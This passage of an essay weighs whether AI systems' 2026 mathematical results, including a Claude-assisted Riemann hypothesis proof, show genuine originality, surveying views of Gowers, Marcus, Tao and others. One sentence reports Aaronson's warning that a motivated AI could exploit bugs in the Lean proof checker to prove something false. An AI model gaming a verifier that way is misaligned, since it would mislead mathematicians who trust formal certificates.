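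But he wrote that models "can find proofs of difficult statements as well" and expected them to improve quickly. The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* criticizes The Decoder for nevertheless summarizing him as calling the models poor creative thinkers.

### How his analysis held up

Gowers had expected his essay to become mainly a record of early August, and his observation about famous results held for about two months. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis is a statement about every zero, and counterexamples made up only about a fifth of OpenAI's October results. The Riemann hypothesis followed in November.

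His explanation in terms of search is harder to test. It fits Claude's result on the zeta zeros well, since that came after 650 failed ideas. At first sight, it fits the October results less well. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the computing at $100 to $1,000 per result, which they say rules out swarms of 10,000 agents like the one OpenAI used on the Navier–Stokes equations. But the estimate leaves out computing spent on the problems that weren't solved, and a few hours of computing can cover many more ideas than a person could try. Alpöge chose the direction for the work on the Riemann hypothesis, so the sense of where to look may have been his.

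Gowers also said that a proof as surprising as the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem would convince him that models had overcome this limit. The problem asks how many of the $3^n$ points with $n$ coordinates, each equal to 0, 1 or 2, you can choose without any three lying on a line. The best upper bound had been only slightly smaller than $3^n$ until a short argument cut it to about $2.76^n$. Gowers remembers that the method was utterly different from anything he had thought of trying, and that a flurry of work followed.

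The quasi-Riemann proof meets part of this standard. It went far beyond every earlier bound, and others extended it within weeks. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Tim Santens said he had thought such a theorem was "complete science fiction". The method meets the standard less well, because the experts who analyzed it found well-known ideas combined in a surprising way. But a strict judge could fail the cap-set proof on similar grounds, since it relies on counting polynomials, and mathematicians had used polynomials on such problems for years.

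### Recombination in human mathematics

Experts often use "original" for work that others would call recombination. *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* (Castelvecchi, May 2026) reported that mathematicians had begun to see glimpses of original thought in the models' output. The evidence was the surprising connections the models made between subfields.

Roman Sauer reacted similarly to the October release. He told Proofs and Prompts that mathematicians have only a few tricks, which they apply again and again. One of his own is to replace a smooth space with an object from ergodic theory, a field that studies long-run averages. He found this trick in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart", and he called the solutions "deeply creative" even though their main ingredient wasn't new.

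A harder version of Nathanson's problem lets us look at one such idea closely. It concerns sums of more than two numbers. Isaac Rajagopal, a student at MIT, had built sets for it from sequences like 1, 4, 16, 64, in which each number is four times the one before. He needed these sequences because they produce a controlled number of coincidences, such as

$$1+1+1+1=4+0+0+0.$$

Unfortunately, their terms grow exponentially. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro broke the chain into separate pairs, $u$ and $4u$. It took the values of $u$ from a compact set with almost no other coincidences, using a kind of construction that dates from 1938. The pairs produce about half as many coincidences as the chain, which is enough. The numbers grow only like a power of $k$.

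Rajagopal, who wrote part of Gowers's post, said the idea was completely original as far as he could tell, and that he would have been proud to find it after a week or two. The model took less than an hour, with no mathematical input from Gowers. Gowers thought the result would make a reasonable chapter of a doctoral thesis that leaned very heavily on Rajagopal's work. The two assessments are compatible because the sets and most of the proof came from earlier papers, but the decision to break the chain was apparently new.

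Gowers also observed that a lot of good human mathematics combines existing knowledge and techniques. If so, "only recombination" would describe most mathematicians' papers too. The skeptic's best answer is that people invented what is being combined, such as theta functions and Gauss sums. Tao points out that the models' training data consists of theories that people spent centuries building and rebuilding. So recombination may account for most human mathematics, but not all of it.

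The dispute is then about whether the models are unable to produce new concepts or whether theorems rarely need them. If one theorem in a thousand needs a new concept, a random collection of 372 results has a 69% chance of containing none that do. If the share is one in a hundred, the chance is only 2%. Nobody knows the real share, and experts have read few of the 372 proofs closely. The quasi-Riemann proof used none of the new concepts that mathematicians had expected, so it is little evidence of how the model would handle a problem that needed one.

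Mathematicians can also compare people and machines by the credit a proof would earn. The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026) quotes the mathematician Alex Kontorovich on the October release, "If a human did this, it would be an instant Fields Medal". A critic who would have called the same proof original if a person had written it needs a reason other than its machine authorship to call it mere recombination.

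### Marcus on the Riemann proof

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has criticized language models for years, makes a careful version of his case in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026). Writing two days after Alpöge's announcement, he called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but argued that people were misreading it.

Marcus first points out that an exceptional mathematician steered Claude for months, and he believes that current AI could not have found the proof alone. This objection holds for the Riemann hypothesis, because nobody has shown that a model could prove it unaided. It doesn't extend to AI mathematics in general, since most of the October results came from single prompts and no mathematician steered Claude's August work on the zeta zeros.

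Marcus also stresses how much the proof depended on Lean and on Mathlib, a library of more than two million lines that people spent years writing. But a checker like Lean can only reject bad steps without suggesting good ones, and the proof was originally about eight times as long as Mathlib. Models had also produced new proofs without Lean, including the ones that referees accepted in First Proof.

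He does have a good point about reliability. Without Lean, nobody could have trusted a written proof of 250,000 pages. The computer scientist Aaronson (2026) noted in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that no AI result with a Lean certificate had needed retraction so far, while several without one had. He also warned that a sufficiently motivated AI could exploit bugs in Lean to prove something false, though he saw no sign of this here.

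The proof reminds Marcus of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 by what he calls "brute force". Making many attempts clearly helped with some of the 2026 results. But Deep Blue chose among a few dozen legal moves at a time, while a proof search has endlessly many possible intermediate statements, almost all of them useless. A blind search would fail, so the models must have had some way of picking promising steps. The length of the Riemann proof isn't evidence of brute force either, since Anthropic's staff cut it to a small fraction of its original size within days.

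Finally, Marcus wrote that the proof had introduced no new techniques or concepts, so far as he had heard. That was a fair report after two days, but a fuller reading could still change it. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". Claude's long chain of theta lifts may turn out to be a new technique. Alpöge thinks that mathematics still lacks the right concepts here and that the difficulty of the proof is a sign of this. So the Riemann proof can't yet count for or against the new-idea claim.

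### Transfer beyond fields with checkable answers

Marcus argues that success in mathematics may not carry over to medicine, business or robotics, because those fields have nothing comparable to mathematics' formal verification and huge library of verified results. He considers this point the most important for judging AI's future impact. He quotes the journalist Jeremy Kahn, who observed that solving the Riemann hypothesis doesn't help anyone negotiate a contract. Marcus also says he predicted in 2024 that verifiable methods would help mathematics more than other fields.

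All of this may be true without bearing on whether the proofs are new, because a system could be inventive in one field and useless in every other. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, compares the proof to Move 37, a move by the Go program AlphaGo in 2016 that startled professional players. AlphaGo couldn't play chess or negotiate a contract, but it still played a move that experts hadn't considered.

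The evidence on transfer is mixed. Deep Blue was built for chess, while the models that write proofs descend from general chatbots. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, names software engineering and cybersecurity as the other two fields in which AI advanced enormously over the past year. Both are fields where a program can often test whether an attempt worked, as Marcus's view would predict. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the methods to generalize to "anything you can definitely test", including AI research. He and Marcus thus agree that testability sets the limit. They disagree about how much important work falls within that limit, and mathematical proofs can't settle that.

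### Proofs that nobody understands

The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, object to the word "proof". For most of history, they argue, somebody who proved a theorem had to understand the ideas that make it true, and could pass them on. Readers could check the argument themselves instead of taking anyone's word for the theorem. The usual ideal is a formal proof, but now that AI produces these in bulk, they think that mathematicians may have to reconsider what they want from a proof, and that an argument nobody can follow lacks much of it.

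They are right that something is missing, and many mathematicians feel the same. Aaronson expects them to be satisfied only when they can reconstruct the ideas for themselves, which he thinks will probably take years. But understanding a result is different from discovering it. Before November 20, nobody knew that the Riemann hypothesis was true, and now we do. How long people take to follow the steps that led there doesn't affect whether those steps were new.

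Arguments written for human readers, like Masullo's rival proof of the Riemann hypothesis, can also be wrong. According to McBurnett, about ninety people and their coding agents translated that proof into the language of Lean, a proof assistant. They found 293 statements that were false as printed and showed that the whole argument rested on a step equivalent to the hypothesis. De Toffoli and Duede acknowledge that human proofs often contain gaps and mistakes, but reply that mathematicians have social ways of catching them. In this case, the social effort depended on Lean.

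The gap in understanding may also be temporary. By the end of November, Rubinstein had added a 45-page outline of the shortened proof to his longer guide, and Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State had produced a 73-page account with Claude that lists the steps accepted on trust. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports that hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theater on December 1 to hear about the proof.

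De Toffoli and Duede's objection matters most for novelty when people read the proofs, because readers can't judge whether an idea is new until they have found it. Like First Proof's referees, Tao complains that AI-written proofs often pass too quickly over the most interesting part, and he also worries about their polish. In a proof written by a person, an apology or an unusually careful lemma shows the reader where the difficulty was. These signs are missing when every step is presented as equally easy, so an original step in an AI proof could go unnoticed for some time.

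### Finding problems and building theories

Nobody gave Claude the lemmas in the Riemann proof, so it presumably found some of them itself, which Litt often considers harder than proving them. Choosing what to study is less constrained than finding lemmas. A solver can tell that a lemma was the right one when the theorem follows, but there is no such test for a new definition or question. In May, Gowers noted that combinatorialists tend to start from a problem and work backward, while mathematicians in other areas start from a set of related ideas and see where they lead. Those mathematicians need to tell interesting observations from dull ones, and he didn't know how well models would do that.

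The public results of 2026 don't address his point, because people chose the problems. Tao considers theory building at least as significant as problem solving and says it needs its own analysis. Pavel Etingof and Slava Gerovitch of MIT, whom McBurnett quotes, expect AI to help with new questions too, by "enlarging the space" in which people can ask them. (Etingof has consulted for Anthropic since July.) There is no track record yet to compare this forecast with.

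### Whether the bar has moved

Some earlier statements are dated, so we can compare them with what happened next. The September 2024 and October 2026 statements come from Häggström, and the August 2026 one comes from *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026), an essay that also called AI's results stunning.

| Date | Statement | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Marcus accused an OpenAI employee of "misleading" the public by suggesting that AI might solve the Riemann hypothesis | A proof with Claude 26 months later |
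| January 2026 | Litt put the models at about the level of a contest problem | The unit distance counterexample in May |
| August 2026 | Models are "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians" | The quasi-Riemann hypothesis in October |
| October 2026 | Tao suggested 2050 for the Riemann hypothesis | A proof about a month later |

After the 2025 IMO, people could object that olympiad problems are puzzles with known answers, as Quanta Magazine recalled in April 2026. By autumn, models had solved open questions, including famous ones, and the objections had shifted to human help, understanding and new concepts.

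Some of this is fair. Litt and Tao were wrong about what models could do, but they had offered estimates, not promises. Gowers keeps revising his views in public and says so. People valued theories and definitions above solved problems long before AI, so skeptics who ask for them now didn't invent that standard out of embarrassment. Marcus's record is mixed. He treated the ambition to solve the Riemann hypothesis as misleading, and an expert working with AI has now solved it, but his argument about verification is consistent with what he says he predicted in 2024.

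Lowering one's estimate of a problem's difficulty after AI solves it is less defensible. Häggström mentions the suggestion that a problem solved sooner than expected may have been easier than expected. That could be true of one neglected conjecture, but applying it to every result would make the claim that AI can't solve hard problems impossible to refute. Gowers published his cap-set standard before the October and November proofs, so anyone can judge those proofs by it as mathematicians come to understand them.
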